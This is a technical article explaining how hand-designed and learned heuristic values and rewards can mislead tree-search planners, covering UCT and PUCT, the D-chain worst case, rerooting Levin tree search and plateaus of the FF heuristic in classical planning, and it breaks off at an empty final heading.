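# Hand-designed and learned reward signals in tree search, and how they mislead planners

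## How tree search uses rewards and heuristic values

Tree search is a family of artificial intelligence methods that choose an action by first examining possible futures. A program that does this is called a planner. It starts from the present situation, works out where each available action leads, and repeats the process from each new situation, building a branching record called the tree. Tree search is used in chess and Go programs, many automated theorem provers, and some methods for making language models reason in steps.

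Trees of this kind are too large for any computer to search in full. If every turn offers 30 legal moves, there are about 590 trillion ways to play the next ten turns. A planner therefore nearly always stops searching before it reaches success or failure, and it guides the search with substitutes: an estimate of how promising an unfinished position is, a bonus for reaching somewhere new, or a score from a trained model. People write some of these substitutes by hand and learn others from data, and a bad one can send the whole search to the wrong part of the tree.

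### States, rewards and values

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state once the planner acts, and a reward, which is a number attached to each step. James, Konidaris and Rosman (2017), in *An Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, use the standard definitions that follow from it. The return is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

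$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The value of a state is the expected return from that state onward. This depends on how the planner acts later, so the true value, $V^*(s)$, is defined as the expected return when the planner acts optimally. In a game that gives a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, the true value of a position is the probability of winning from it with best play.

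Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011), in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, distinguish the designer's reward from the planner's. The objective reward, which other authors call "extrinsic reward", defines what the designer wants. The internal reward is what the planner adds up while it searches. Most systems use one function for both, but this isn't necessary, and Sorg and colleagues argue that a planner with limited computing power can collect more of the objective reward by maximising a different one. An internal reward for something other than the task itself, such as arriving in a new state, is an intrinsic reward.

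Now suppose the planner can look only $H$ steps ahead. It adds up the rewards it can see and then puts a number on the state where it stopped:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{H-1} \gamma^i R(s_i, a_i, s_{i+1}) + \gamma^H L(s_H)$$

Here $R$ is the step reward and $L(s_H)$ is the heuristic value of the last state, the leaf. Applying $L$ to the leaves is called leaf evaluation. If $L$ equalled $V^*$ and the planner enumerated every path to depth $H$, the short horizon would not make its choices worse. But a planner with $V^*$ would only need to look one step ahead.

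### One simulation of Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) builds its tree one simulated path at a time and runs more simulations through branches that have scored well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a simulation into four phases.

1. *Selection.* Starting at the root, which is the present state, the planner follows existing branches downward and picks an action at each node by a fixed rule.
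2. *Expansion.* When it reaches a state that is not yet in the tree, it adds a node.
3. *Evaluation.* It puts a number on the new state.
4. *Backup.* It carries the number back up the path and updates the visit count and average score of every branch along the way.

*Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) lists handcrafted heuristics, trained estimators such as neural networks, and random playouts as ways to estimate a leaf's value in the evaluation phase. A playout, or rollout, continues from the leaf with quickly chosen, often random actions until the game ends, and its outcome becomes the estimate.

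The selection rule has to divide simulations between branches that look good and branches about which little is known. The standard answer is UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), which Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, introduced in 2006. They treated each node as a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, a problem with a good known solution, and carried that solution over to trees. In its common form UCT picks

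$$a^* = \arg\max_a \left[ Q(s,a) + c \sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}} \right]$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the average score of past simulations that took action $a$ in state $s$, $N(s)$ counts visits to the state, $N(s,a)$ counts the times the planner took that action there, and $c$ is a constant that someone has to choose. The square root is the exploration term. It shrinks each time the planner takes the action and creeps upward, with the logarithm, while the planner takes others.

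AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described in 2017, uses a variant named PUCT:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \left[ Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}} \sqrt{M(s)}\, \frac{P(s,a)}{1 + N(s,a)} \right]$$

The prior $P(s,a)$ is the probability that a neural network assigns to action $a$ before any search. $M(s)$ is the number of simulations that have continued from state $s$ through any action, and $c_{\text{puct}}$ plays the same role as $c$. The search visits actions with high priors early, but may take a very long time to first visit an action with a tiny prior.

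Backup is easiest to see in the general form from *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced MuZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also learns its own model of the environment. If a simulation ends at a leaf at depth $l$ with estimated value $v^l$, the return credited from depth $k$ is

$$G^k = r_{k+1} + \gamma r_{k+2} + \dots + \gamma^{l-k-1} r_l + \gamma^{l-k} v^l$$

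and the branch's new average is the old one with $G^k$ mixed in at equal weight per visit. In Go there are no rewards along the way and no discount, so $Q$ is simply the mean of all leaf values beneath the branch. When the budget runs out, the planner plays either the action with the best average or the one with the most visits.

### Where a substitute signal gets in

Errors most obviously enter tree search through leaf evaluation. A wrong leaf value loses influence as later simulations go deeper and their estimates are averaged in, so after $n$ visits the first estimate has a weight of $1/n$. This makes the average more accurate only if the deeper estimates are better.

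When a designer adds a bonus to a step, every simulation through that step collects it, and further search does not dilute it as it would a leaf value. This makes a badly chosen bonus harder to correct. One special form of bonus, potential-based shaping, is equivalent to leaf evaluation. Sorg and colleagues see an advantage in step rewards because they can depend on the whole path, while a leaf value depends only on where the path ended.

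The prior $P(s,a)$ affects only which branches the planner tries, and is not part of $Q$. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) shows that the prior's influence weakens slowly, roughly as one over the square root of the number of simulations. If $c_{\text{puct}} = 1$, one action returns 0.7 every time, and another has a prior of 0.01 and a starting estimate of zero, then by the formula above the second action gets its first visit after about 5,100 simulations. AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 per move in self-play, and Silver and colleagues mixed random noise into the priors at the root so that any move might be tried.

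Pruning is the harshest of the four because the planner cannot correct a mistaken judgment about a branch it never adds. Silver and colleagues note that all earlier Go programs excluded moves that fill in a player's own eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive. AlphaGo Zero allowed every legal move. With language models, some pruning is unavoidable. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an expansion phase that adds reasoning steps sampled from the model, so any step the model does not sample is absent from the tree. Beam search, a simpler method, keeps a fixed number of top-scoring candidates at each level and permanently discards the rest.

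The exploration term and an intrinsic reward both send the planner towards unfamiliar places, but only the intrinsic reward is added to the value estimates. The planner uses the exploration term to select an action and then discards it, whereas an intrinsic reward is part of the reward $r$, and therefore of the return $G$ and the stored average $Q$. If one branch is worth 0.5 by the objective and another 0.7, a large exploration term may send many simulations down the first, but its stored average remains 0.5 and the planner ends up choosing the second. A novelty bonus of 0.3 on the first branch would raise its average to 0.8, and the planner would choose it instead. The exploration term still affects $Q$ indirectly, because it determines which leaves go into each average, and this effect can seriously harm planning.

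### Who made the signal, and whether it is right

People often confuse whether a person or a training process produced a heuristic value or internal reward with whether it agrees with the objective reward. Here, a signal is misspecified if it ranks some choices differently from the objective reward, so even a very inaccurate signal is not misspecified if it puts the choices in the same order.

In an example from James and colleagues, states run from 0 to $N$ along a line, each step gives a reward of −1, and the episode ends at $N$. The true value of state $s$ is $s - N$, but purely random rollouts estimate it as $(N + s + 1)(s - N)$. With $N = 10$, the state next to the goal gets an estimate of −20 when its true value is −1, and state 0 gets −110 when its true value is −10. These estimates are far too low, but they rank the states correctly, so a planner that looks one step ahead with them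 acts optimally.

They also varied hand-designed rollouts. In 10,000 small game trees with five actions per state, five levels and only 30 simulations per move, they concentrated the rollouts on different actions. Rollouts concentrated on the correct action gave the best results, while those concentrated just as tightly on a wrong action did worse than random ones. All the rollouts were hand-designed, and the results depended on whether they favored the correct action.

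Learned signals are also more reliable in some domains than in others. MuZero trained its models for Go and Atari by essentially the same method. In Go, play kept improving with searches up to a hundred times longer than those used in training. In Atari games, the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations and then slipped slightly, which the MuZero paper attributes to a less accurate model. Knowing whether a signal is learned or handwritten is therefore not enough to tell whether it is misspecified, but the distinction does affect how a fault is repaired and how long it lasts. Wei and colleagues distinguish a reward that guides a single search and is then discarded from one that also trains the model, where an error would end up in the model's weights.

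### A worked example

Suppose a planner has two actions, with no intermediate rewards and no discount. Action A leads to a state with a heuristic value of 0.7 and a true value of 0.4. Action B leads to a state with a heuristic value of 0.2, followed by a state with a true value of 0.9. The planner evaluates that last state correctly once it reaches it.

If the heuristic rates A at 0.7 and B at 0.2, a search one step deep picks A and gets 0.4, when B could have led to 0.9. A search that enumerates every path two steps deep finds the 0.9 and picks B, even if it still overrates A at 0.7.

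MCTS sits in between, because it uses the same wrong values to allocate its simulations. The first visit to B records 0.2. If B's state has a single continuation, each later visit returns 0.9, and the average after $n$ visits is $0.9 - 0.7/n$, which is 0.55 after two visits, 0.67 after three and 0.725 after four. So B needs four visits to overtake A's 0.7. If B's state also has bad continuations worth 0.2, the good one must receive more than five sevenths of the visits before B's average passes 0.7. Sorg and colleagues call this sort of error search control bias, in which early simulations pass through poor actions and their low returns stay in the average. Backing up the maximum instead would give B a value of 0.9 as soon as a simulation returned it, but taking a maximum over noisy estimates biases values upward.

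Getting B a second visit is harder, because UCT's exploration term must first make up the gap between the two actions' averages. How long this takes depends on $c$ and on the values returned from the states beneath A. The table shows which simulation is the first to return to B after one visit to each action, calculated from the UCT formula. In the middle column, every visit to A after the first returns the true value of 0.4. In the right-hand column, the states beneath A carry the same error, so every visit to A returns 0.7.

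| Exploration constant $c$ | A's error corrected from the second visit | A's error persists |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6th simulation | 11th simulation |
| 0.25 | 10th | 126th |
| 0.1 | 136th | about the 72 billionth |

If the error persists, the wait grows roughly as $e^{(\Delta/c)^2}$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two averages, here 0.5. Halving the constant $c$ therefore raises the wait to the fourth power. The search recovers quickly if looking deeper corrects the value of the overrated branch. Otherwise, recovery depends on $c$, which was quite possibly tuned on other problems.

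### Two ways to be stuck

A local optimum of a planner is a choice or subtree that looks best under the guiding signal and keeps the search from moving on, even though a better one exists under the objective. A "stuck" planner may make the wrong final choice or keep searching an inferior subtree. These problems often occur together, but one can occur without the other.

In the table's middle row with the persistent error, B has had six visits after 130 simulations and averages 0.78, so a planner that plays the action with the best average picks B. A has had 124 visits, so a planner that plays the most visited action picks A, and keeps picking it until simulation 249. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* makes the general criticism that visit counts can take many simulations to reflect a newly found good leaf.

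James and colleagues produced both failures in one experiment. They had UCT search for the highest point of a function on the interval from 0 to 1 by repeatedly choosing the left or right half. The left side had peaks of height 1 but oscillated sharply, while the right side was smoother, with peaks of 0.85. UCT searched mostly the smoother side at first and moved to the left side late, when its estimates there were still based on few samples. Its answers averaged 0.67, lower than even the peaks on the smoother side.

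A planner can also choose wrongly without its search getting stuck in one part of the tree. Nguyen and Ramanujan built artificial two-player games in which, at the harshest setting, every move other than the best one throws away a win. At that setting, UCT made worse choices with larger budgets, up to 100,000 simulations, than with 10, whichever exploration constant, branching factor or heuristic they tried. They also proved that with a large enough exploration constant, this happens even when every leaf value is perfect. The planner spreads its simulations evenly, and because wins and losses occur in nearly equal proportion deep under both good and bad moves, the moves' average values converge. The effect almost vanished when only half of the inferior moves were losing ones. A bad final choice is therefore not by itself evidence of a bad signal, and more exploration does not always help.

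### What the convergence guarantee covers

Kocsis and Szepesvári proved a theorem that seems to make all this temporary. For a problem with a finite horizon and rewards between 0 and 1, with a suitably scaled exploration term, the probability that UCT picks the wrong action at the root goes to zero as the number of simulations goes to infinity. (Nguyen and Ramanujan point to a later "corrected" UCT, by Shah, Xie and Xu, with better convergence properties.)

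UCT's convergence guarantee applies only as the number of simulations approaches infinity. In Kocsis and Szepesvári's experiments on random game trees, the number of simulations UCT needed grew roughly as $B^{D/2}$ for $B$ moves per turn and a depth of $D$. With eight moves per turn, that is about 4,000 simulations at depth 8 and 17 million at depth 16, and the worst case is far slower. MuZero uses 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. At budgets like these, the guarantee doesn't show whether a search needs ten more simulations or billions more.

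The theorem also does not guarantee that the planner is adding up the right quantity. Sorg and colleagues observe that UCT's estimates at the root converge to those of an exhaustive search to the same depth, which uses whatever rewards and leaf values the designer supplied. If the depth is fixed at one step in the example above, the planner picks A after a million simulations, just as it does after ten. A planner can avoid this error if its tree grows until it reaches terminal states and it scores those states by the actual result, as AlphaGo Zero does. MuZero instead uses its network's predicted value inside the tree, even for states in which the game is already over.

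## The D-chain, where true rewards draw search away from the best path

A planner can add up the true rewards correctly and still miss the best action for longer than any computer could run. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) introduced the standard example, the D-chain, a family of small artificial problems built to show how badly UCT can do in the worst case.

The D-chain is a binary tree of depth $D$ with one main path. At every state on the path, the planner can stay on it or leave. Leaving after $d$ steps gives a reward of $1 - (d+1)/D$, staying for all $D$ steps gives 1, and there are no other rewards. If $D = 32$, leaving at once gives 31/32, leaving one step later gives 30/32, and so on down to 0 at the last exit.

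The planner's internal reward in the D-chain is the objective reward, without noise or bonuses. But until the planner reaches the end of the chain, it can estimate the value of staying only from the exits it has tried. Each of these exits gives a smaller reward than the one before, so staying looks worse the deeper the planner searches. Backing up the maximum instead of the average would not help, because even the best reward found further along is lower than the reward for leaving now.

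### Deriving the lower bound

*Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) proves how many simulations a search must run before it first reaches the end of the chain. The simplest case is "polynomial" UCT, which comes from the 2007 paper and has a faster-growing exploration term.

Let $m_d$ be the number of simulations that have passed through the state $d$ steps along the path, and $e_d$ the number that left the path from the state just before it. Polynomial UCT scores staying and leaving by their average rewards plus

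$$\frac{m_{d-1}^{1/4}}{m_d^{1/2}} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{m_{d-1}^{1/4}}{e_d^{1/2}}$$

respectively. Now take the simulation that first reaches the end. It chose to stay at every state, so staying must have scored at least as high as leaving each time:

$$X_d + \frac{m_{d-1}^{1/4}}{m_d^{1/2}} \;\ge\; \left(1 - \frac{d}{D}\right) + \frac{m_{d-1}^{1/4}}{e_d^{1/2}}$$

Here $X_d$ is the average reward from staying. All earlier simulations that stayed took a later exit, so $X_d$ is at most $1 - (d+1)/D$. The exploration term for staying therefore has to make up a gap of at least $1/D$:

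$$\frac{m_{d-1}^{1/4}}{m_d^{1/2}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{D} + \frac{m_{d-1}^{1/4}}{e_d^{1/2}}$$

Dropping the last term and rearranging gives the recursion

$$m_{d-1} \ge \left(\frac{m_d}{D^2}\right)^2$$

So each step back towards the root divides the number of visits by $D^2$ and then squares the result. Repeating this produces doubly exponential growth, but only once $m_d$ is larger than $D^4$. Near the end of the path, the counts are too small for the recursion to be useful.

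The same inequality also covers the slow start. Dropping the $1/D$ instead gives $m_d \le e_d$, which means that the search has stayed no more often than it has left. Since $m_{d-1} = m_d + e_d$, the counts at least double with each step back. The last state before the end has had one earlier visit, so $m_d \ge 2^{D-1-d}$. Doubling eventually lifts the count above $D^4$, and squaring takes over from there. The total number of simulations $T$ then satisfies

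$$T \ge 2^{2^{\lfloor D - 2 - 4\log_2 D \rfloor}}$$

For $D = 32$, $D^4$ is $2^{20}$. The table applies the doubling up to the state ten steps from the root and the squaring after that.

| Steps from the root | Simulations that must have passed through |
|---|---|
| 31 | 1 |
| 20 | $2^{11}$ = 2,048 |
| 10 | $2^{21}$, about 2 million |
| 8 | $2^{24}$, about 17 million |
| 6 | $2^{36}$, about 69 billion |
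| 4 | $2^{84}$, about $10^{25}$ |
| 2 | $2^{276}$, about $10^{83}$ |
| 0 | $2^{1044}$, about $10^{314}$ |

The closed formula is slightly looser and gives $2^{2^{10}} = 2^{1024}$, or about $10^{308}$. A full binary tree of depth 32 has only $2^{32}$ leaves, about 4.3 billion, which an ordinary computer can check one by one.

The 2007 proof did not account for the slow start because it added the exponents of $D^4$ in the recursion as 1 + 2 + 3 and so on, although they double each time. With the correct sum, an argument that starts from the end of the path gives no bound.

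The corrected formula is weak for short chains. At $D = 25$ it guarantees only $2^{16}$ simulations, and it first exceeds the number of leaves at $D = 26$. (The paper's own worked examples are larger, apparently because they use natural logarithms where the formula needs base 2.)

### AlphaZero's rule and UCT do worse

AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess and shogi, selects actions by PUCT. If the prior gives both actions a probability of one half, its exploration term for staying is $c\sqrt{m_{d-1}}/(m_d+1)$, where $c$ is half of $c_{\text{puct}}$. Orseau and Munos run the same argument and get

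$$m_{d-1} \ge \left(\frac{m_d}{cD}\right)^2, \qquad T \ge 2^{2^{\lfloor D - 1 - 2\log_2 (cD) \rfloor}}$$

Squaring now dominates from $c^2D^2$ instead of $D^4$, so it starts closer to the end of the path and is repeated over more steps. With $D = 32$ and $c = 2$, the bound is $2^{2^{19}}$, a number with about 158,000 digits.

UCT is worse still because its exploration term grows only with the logarithm of the visits. The recursion becomes

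$$m_{d-1} \ge \exp\left(\frac{m_d}{2D^2}\right)$$

For $D = 32$, doubling brings the count to 131,072 at the state 14 steps from the root. One step closer to the root, it's at least $e^{64}$, or about $6 \times 10^{27}$. A step closer still, it's at least $e$ to the power of $3 \times 10^{24}$, and twelve more exponentials remain before the root. A single overrated action makes UCT wait exponentially long, and on the D-chain these waits are nested because the search has to wait at one state for each visit to the next.

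UCT still finds the best action in the limit. Coquelin and Munos describe the long wait as a transitory phase, after which regret (the reward lost by not always taking the best path) grows only logarithmically.

### Limits of the result

The proof relies on several conditions that are unfavourable to the search. The tree is deterministic, and ties go to the exit, so the search tries each exit before staying. For AlphaZero's rule, the proof also assumes a uniform prior and value estimates that are only averages of rewards. A network that gave staying a prior of 0.99 would invalidate the proof's doubling step, and one that recognised the main path as valuable could remove the problem.

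The bound also doesn't cover a planner that avoids finished leaves. If each exit ends the episode, the 32-step chain has only 33 outcomes, and a planner that never repeats one reaches the end within 33 complete simulations. Orseau and Munos therefore suggest treating the tree as infinite, so there is always more to search behind an exit. This is a fair model of large problems, where a planner rarely exhausts a branch. Standard UCT, however, would do badly even on the version with 33 outcomes.

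The failure does not require a very long chain. In *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration*, Painter, Baioumy and colleagues (2024) ran UCT on a chain of depth 10, which is too short for the formal bound to guarantee anything. UCT still recommended leaving at once for a reward of 0.9.

The loss in these examples is small (a reward of 0.9 instead of 1, or one thirty-second of the reward on the 32-step chain), but it can be made much larger. Suppose we halve the reward at every exit on the 32-step chain and keep the reward at the end at 1. Leaving at once now forfeits more than half of the reward. The gap between neighbouring exits shrinks to $1/64$, and the same derivation for polynomial UCT gives at least $2^{64}$ simulations, about 18 quintillion, which is far below $2^{1024}$ but still infeasible.

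### More exploration, and what it costs

Coquelin and Munos trace the problem to an exploration term that is too small. UCT treats an action's average reward plus this term as an upper limit on the action's value, which is justified only if the rewards come from a fixed distribution. In a tree, the distribution changes because the rewards depend on which deeper branches the search has tried so far.

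Their first remedy multiplies the exploration term by a factor that grows exponentially with the remaining depth, roughly as $(1+\sqrt{2})^{D-d}$. This makes the upper limits valid with high probability and reduces the worst case to a single exponential in $D$. But for the two actions at the root of a 32-step chain, the factor is about 1.25 trillion, so the exploration term outweighs any difference in reward for a very long time. If one branch contained only zeros and the other only ones, ordinary UCT would soon favor the branch of ones, while the modified version would keep sampling both almost equally for a time exponential in the depth.

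Coquelin and Munos also tried ignoring the tree and treating each leaf as a separate slot machine. This is safe too, but there are $2^D$ leaves. A third method, the Bandit Algorithm for Smooth Trees, saves work when leaves in the same branch have similar values, because a few samples are then enough to rule out the whole branch. They need to assume a limit on how far the leaves below an optimal state can fall short of the best one. This limit is useless on the D-chain, because the last exit gives a reward of 0 and the end right next to it gives a reward of 1.

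"Corrected" UCT addresses a different fault, a gap in the original proof that UCT converges. In *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Shah, Xie and Xu (2019) point out that the proof assumes an independence that rewards inside a tree do not have. They replace the logarithm in the exploration term with a power. For a fixed search depth and deterministic transitions, they prove that the expected error of the root's value shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ simulations, apart from an error inherited from the leaf values.

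But their new term is proportional to $m_{d-1}^{1/4}/\sqrt{m_d}$, the same form as in polynomial UCT. Its multiplier varies with depth and may be large, so the figure of $2^{1024}$ does not carry over directly, but the squaring recursion does. Corrected UCT therefore repairs the proof of convergence but does not guarantee fast convergence, because the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate omits constants that depend on the depth and on the gap between the best and second-best actions.

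In *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions*, Cömer, Blüml and colleagues (2025) extended the guarantee to random transitions with fixed probabilities. They note that one can calculate suitable exploration constants from an estimate of the reward gap. On the D-chain, making that estimate would require knowing in advance roughly how much better the undiscovered reward is.

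Painter and colleagues use random exploration instead. An earlier method, maximum entropy tree search (MENTS), picks actions at random with a preference for high values, and adds a bonus for keeping later choices random. It quickly finds the reward of 1 on the 10-step chain. But the bonus enters the value estimates, so it acts as an intrinsic reward. When Painter and colleagues cut the reward at the end to 0.5, leaving at once for 0.9 became the best choice. With its bonus at full weight, MENTS still estimated the value of staying at 2.74, because the long path offers more random choices. More simulations cannot correct this. With a smaller bonus, MENTS makes the right choice on the altered chain but explores too little on the original one.

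Their Boltzmann Tree Search keeps the random selection but drops the bonus from the values. With its temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at 1 and rewards between 0 and 1, it stays on the path with a probability of at least 0.27 at each state, so it needs at most about $2 \times 10^{18}$ simulations on average to reach the end of a 32-step chain. That is far more than checking every leaf would take, but far fewer than $10^{308}$.

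The method also backs up maximum values. When Painter and colleagues applied it to Go, this spread the neural networks' errors, and they got better results by backing up averages instead. That version beat PUCT by 57 games to 43 with equal time per move, though it ran about five times as many simulations.

### Rewards as clues

All these methods weigh an early reward against the unknown value of going deeper. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024) instead uses rewards to decide how to divide the search effort.

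Their starting point, Levin tree search, uses a policy that assigns a probability to each action. It visits states in increasing order of their depth divided by the probability of the path to them. This limits how many states it can visit before it reaches a given solution. The rerooting version in effect starts another such search from every state it visits and divides the effort among these searches in proportion to weights set by a function called the rerooter. The rerooter can use any information available at the state, including a reward. Orseau and colleagues call such information a clue, which may be helpful or misleading.

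If the search reaches the solution $n^*$ at step $T$, then

$$T \le \frac{w_{<T}}{w_1}\, C(n^*)$$

where $w_{<T}$ is the total weight assigned before that step, $w_1$ is the weight of the root, and $C(n^*)$ is the cost of finding the solution from the root alone. On the D-chain, give the root a weight of 1 and every exit a weight equal to its reward. The weights add up to at most $(D+1)/2$. With a uniform policy, the cost from the root is $2^{D+1} - 1$, so the search visits at most $(D+1)2^D$ states, or about 142 billion for $D = 32$. All the exits are misleading clues, but each one takes only its share of the effort, and the shares add up instead of squaring at every level.

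Even one misleading reward can make AlphaZero's rule far slower than rerooting. Suppose one of the root's two actions leads to a reward of 0.5, while the solution lies 32 steps down, somewhere below the other action. By Orseau and colleagues' formulas, AlphaZero's rule with a uniform prior and $c_{\text{puct}} = 2$ needs at least $2^{60}$ simulations, about $10^{18}$, while rerooting needs at most 13 billion visits.

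Rerooting also benefits from good clues. Suppose the solution on the 32-step chain is 32 steps from the root, but behind the exit halfway along. The search then finds it within about 4.3 million visits. In another example, a tree of depth 100 has 1,000 clues at depth 50, and only one of them leads to the solution. Rerooting needs at most about $2 \times 10^{18}$ visits, whereas plain Levin tree search needs at least $2^{99}$, or about $6 \times 10^{29}$.

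The guarantee weakens as the number of clues grows. If clues are everywhere and all have equal weight, the search may never find the solution. Orseau and colleagues fix this by dividing each new weight by the running total, which keeps the search within a logarithmic factor of plain Levin tree search. They warn that their comparisons do not show rerooting to be better than MCTS in general, particularly in problems with random outcomes or an opponent. Rerooting is designed for deterministic problems with a solution to find, such as puzzles or proofs, and the policy must still be good enough to make the remaining search feasible.

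The 2024 paper did not settle how to obtain good weights. In *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, Tuero, Buro and colleagues (2026) tested three rerooters. The first gives more weight to states that a learned heuristic estimates are close to the goal. The second groups connected states into clusters and gives more weight to small clusters, which tend to be newly reached regions. The third is a hybrid that adds the two weights.

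In CraftWorld, where making the wrong item can put the goal out of reach, the hybrid solved test problems after an average of 1,348 node expansions, compared with 2,515 for the heuristic rerooter and 8,803 for the clustering rerooter. The heuristic rerooter was also less stable during training in the games with dead ends. Tuero and colleagues suggest that its learned estimates sometimes directed too much of the search to misleading regions.

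In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the hybrid again beat the other two, with 1,736 expansions, but Weighted A*, a much older search method, needed only 1,201. Where the learned heuristic was reliable, the hybrid's caution led to extra expansions. In the hardest version of BoulderDash, a game about collecting diamonds, it used 97 million expansions in training, compared with 72 million for the heuristic alone.

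## Plateaus and local minima of heuristics in classical planning

In the D-chain, the planner receives true rewards along the way. Classical planning has no rewards before the goal, so an estimate of the remaining distance has to guide the whole search. Lower estimates are better, the reverse of scores in UCT.

A classical planning task has an initial state, a goal and a set of actions whose outcomes are certain. A state is a list of facts, such as "the truck is in Lyon". Each action has preconditions that must hold before the planner can use it, an add list of facts it makes true, and a delete list of facts it makes false. Driving from Lyon to Paris adds "the truck is in Paris" and deletes "the truck is in Lyon". A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one where all the goal facts hold. Tasks with the same kinds of actions form a domain, even if they have different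 numbers of trucks or cities.

### The FF heuristic

*The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2001) describes a planner that estimates the distance to the goal by solving an easier version of the task, in which actions don't delete facts. In this version, a truck that has driven from Lyon to Paris is in both cities at once.

To evaluate a state, FF lists every fact that one round of actions could add, then those a second round could add, and so on until the list contains all the goals. It then works backwards, choosing an action for each goal and for each precondition of the chosen actions, until only facts that already hold remain. The chosen actions form a relaxed plan, and the heuristic value is the number of actions in it. Since nothing is ever deleted, the choices can't conflict, and FF never has to revise one. Finding the shortest relaxed plan, whose length is written $h^+$, is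 NP-hard, so FF accepts one that may be longer.

Ignoring deletions can make a dead end look close to the goal. In Spanner, a benchmark domain, an agent walks down a one-way corridor to a gate, where it must tighten some nuts. Spanners lie along the corridor, and each works only once. Suppose there are two nuts and two spanners, with the second spanner one step after the first and the gate one step after that. Tightening a nut in the real task deletes the fact that the spanner is usable, but the relaxed task ignores this deletion, so one spanner is enough for both nuts.

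| State | Shortest relaxed plan | True distance |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the first spanner, carrying nothing | 5 | 6 |
| Beside the second spanner, carrying the first | 3 | 4 |
| Beside the second spanner's place, carrying both | 3 | 3 |
| At the gate, carrying only the first | 2 | no plan exists |

When the agent stands beside the second spanner, picking it up leaves the estimate at 3, while walking past it lowers the estimate to 2 and makes the task unsolvable.

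### How greedy best-first search gets stuck

Most planners that accept a plan of any length use greedy best-first search, which is also used to search over a language model's reasoning steps. It keeps a queue of the states it has generated but not yet expanded. At each step it takes the state with the lowest heuristic value, generates all its successors and adds them to the queue. If a plan exists in a finite task, the search eventually finds one. But it cannot expand a state with a heuristic value of 39 while any state with a value of 38 or less is in the queue.

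With two spanners, this takes only a few expansions. With 20 nuts and 20 spanners, the spanners spaced one step apart, it takes far more. Once the agent holds a spanner, the estimate is the number of steps to the gate plus 20, however many spanners it carries. Beside the second spanner, with the first in hand, the estimate is 39. Picking up the second leaves it at 39, and walking past gives 38. After the agent walks past, no finite estimate is above 38, so the search must expand every state there with a finite estimate before it tries picking up the second spanner. The agent can reach the gate with any selection of the other 18 spanners, so even before it tightens a nut, there are $2^{18}$ = 262,144 states at the gate from which the goal is unreachable. The same thing then happens at the third spanner.

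Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, ran greedy best-first search on 90 Spanner tasks. With the FF heuristic, the search solved 30, the same number as with no guidance.

### Which domains have local minima

Hoffmann (2011), in *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, analysed 30 benchmark domains using definitions adapted from work on logic problems. A plateau is a set of states with the same heuristic value, where the planner can get from any state to any other without leaving the set. An exit is a state with that same value and a successor with a lower one. A plateau is a bench if the planner can reach an exit without the value changing on the way, but not every state on the plateau is itself an exit. It is a local minimum if the planner cannot reach an exit this way, so the search has to pass through states with higher values to get out.

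A dead end is a state from which no plan reaches the goal. The heuristic recognises a dead end if it gives the state an infinite value, and the planner can then discard it. The state at the gate with one spanner is an unrecognised dead end, since its estimate is 2. Hoffmann proves that if only goal states have a value of zero, any region of unrecognised dead ends contains a local minimum, from which there is no exit.

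Local minima also occur where every action can be undone. In Hoffmann's example from Blocksworld, a robot arm holds block C while B sits on A. The goal is to have B on the table and C on B. The arm must put C down, move B to the table, then pick C up again and stack it on B. The relaxed plan has length 3 because it stacks C on B first and then moves B, which is possible because stacking doesn't delete the fact that B's top is clear in the relaxed problem. Putting C down, the correct first step, raises the estimate to 4. Stacking C on B leaves it at 3, but the arm can then only pick C up again. This minimum is shallow, but if the task is to rebuild a tall stack on top of another block, the estimate rises until the arm has taken the whole stack apart.

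The table sorts the 30 domains by what Hoffmann proved about $h^+$.

| Behaviour of $h^+$ | Domains | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| An exit is always within a fixed number of steps, whatever the size of the task | 12 | Logistics, Gripper, Satellite |
| No local minima, but benches grow with the task | 5 | Towers of Hanoi, Blocksworld without an arm |
| Local minima grow with the task | 7 | Blocksworld with an arm, Driverlog, Rovers |
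| Unrecognised dead ends | 6 | Freecell, Airport, Mystery |

FF escapes a plateau by searching outwards from the current state, level by level, until it finds a state with a lower heuristic value. In the first group this takes a bounded number of levels, so with $h^+$ the whole search would run in polynomial time. FF does very well in 11 of those 12 domains. In the Towers of Hanoi, $h^+$ is the number of discs not yet in place. There are no local minima, but the benches are exponentially large, so a heuristic without local minima can still give little help.

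Blocksworld appears in two rows because its local minima depend on the encoding. They disappear when a single action moves a block, instead of separate actions for picking it up and putting it down. The table lists worst cases for each domain, and a particular set of tasks may avoid them. The proofs concern $h^+$ rather than the value FF computes. The two detect exactly the same dead ends, and in Hoffmann's earlier experiments the rest of the landscape was largely the same in many domains.

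### Monte Carlo tree search with extreme values

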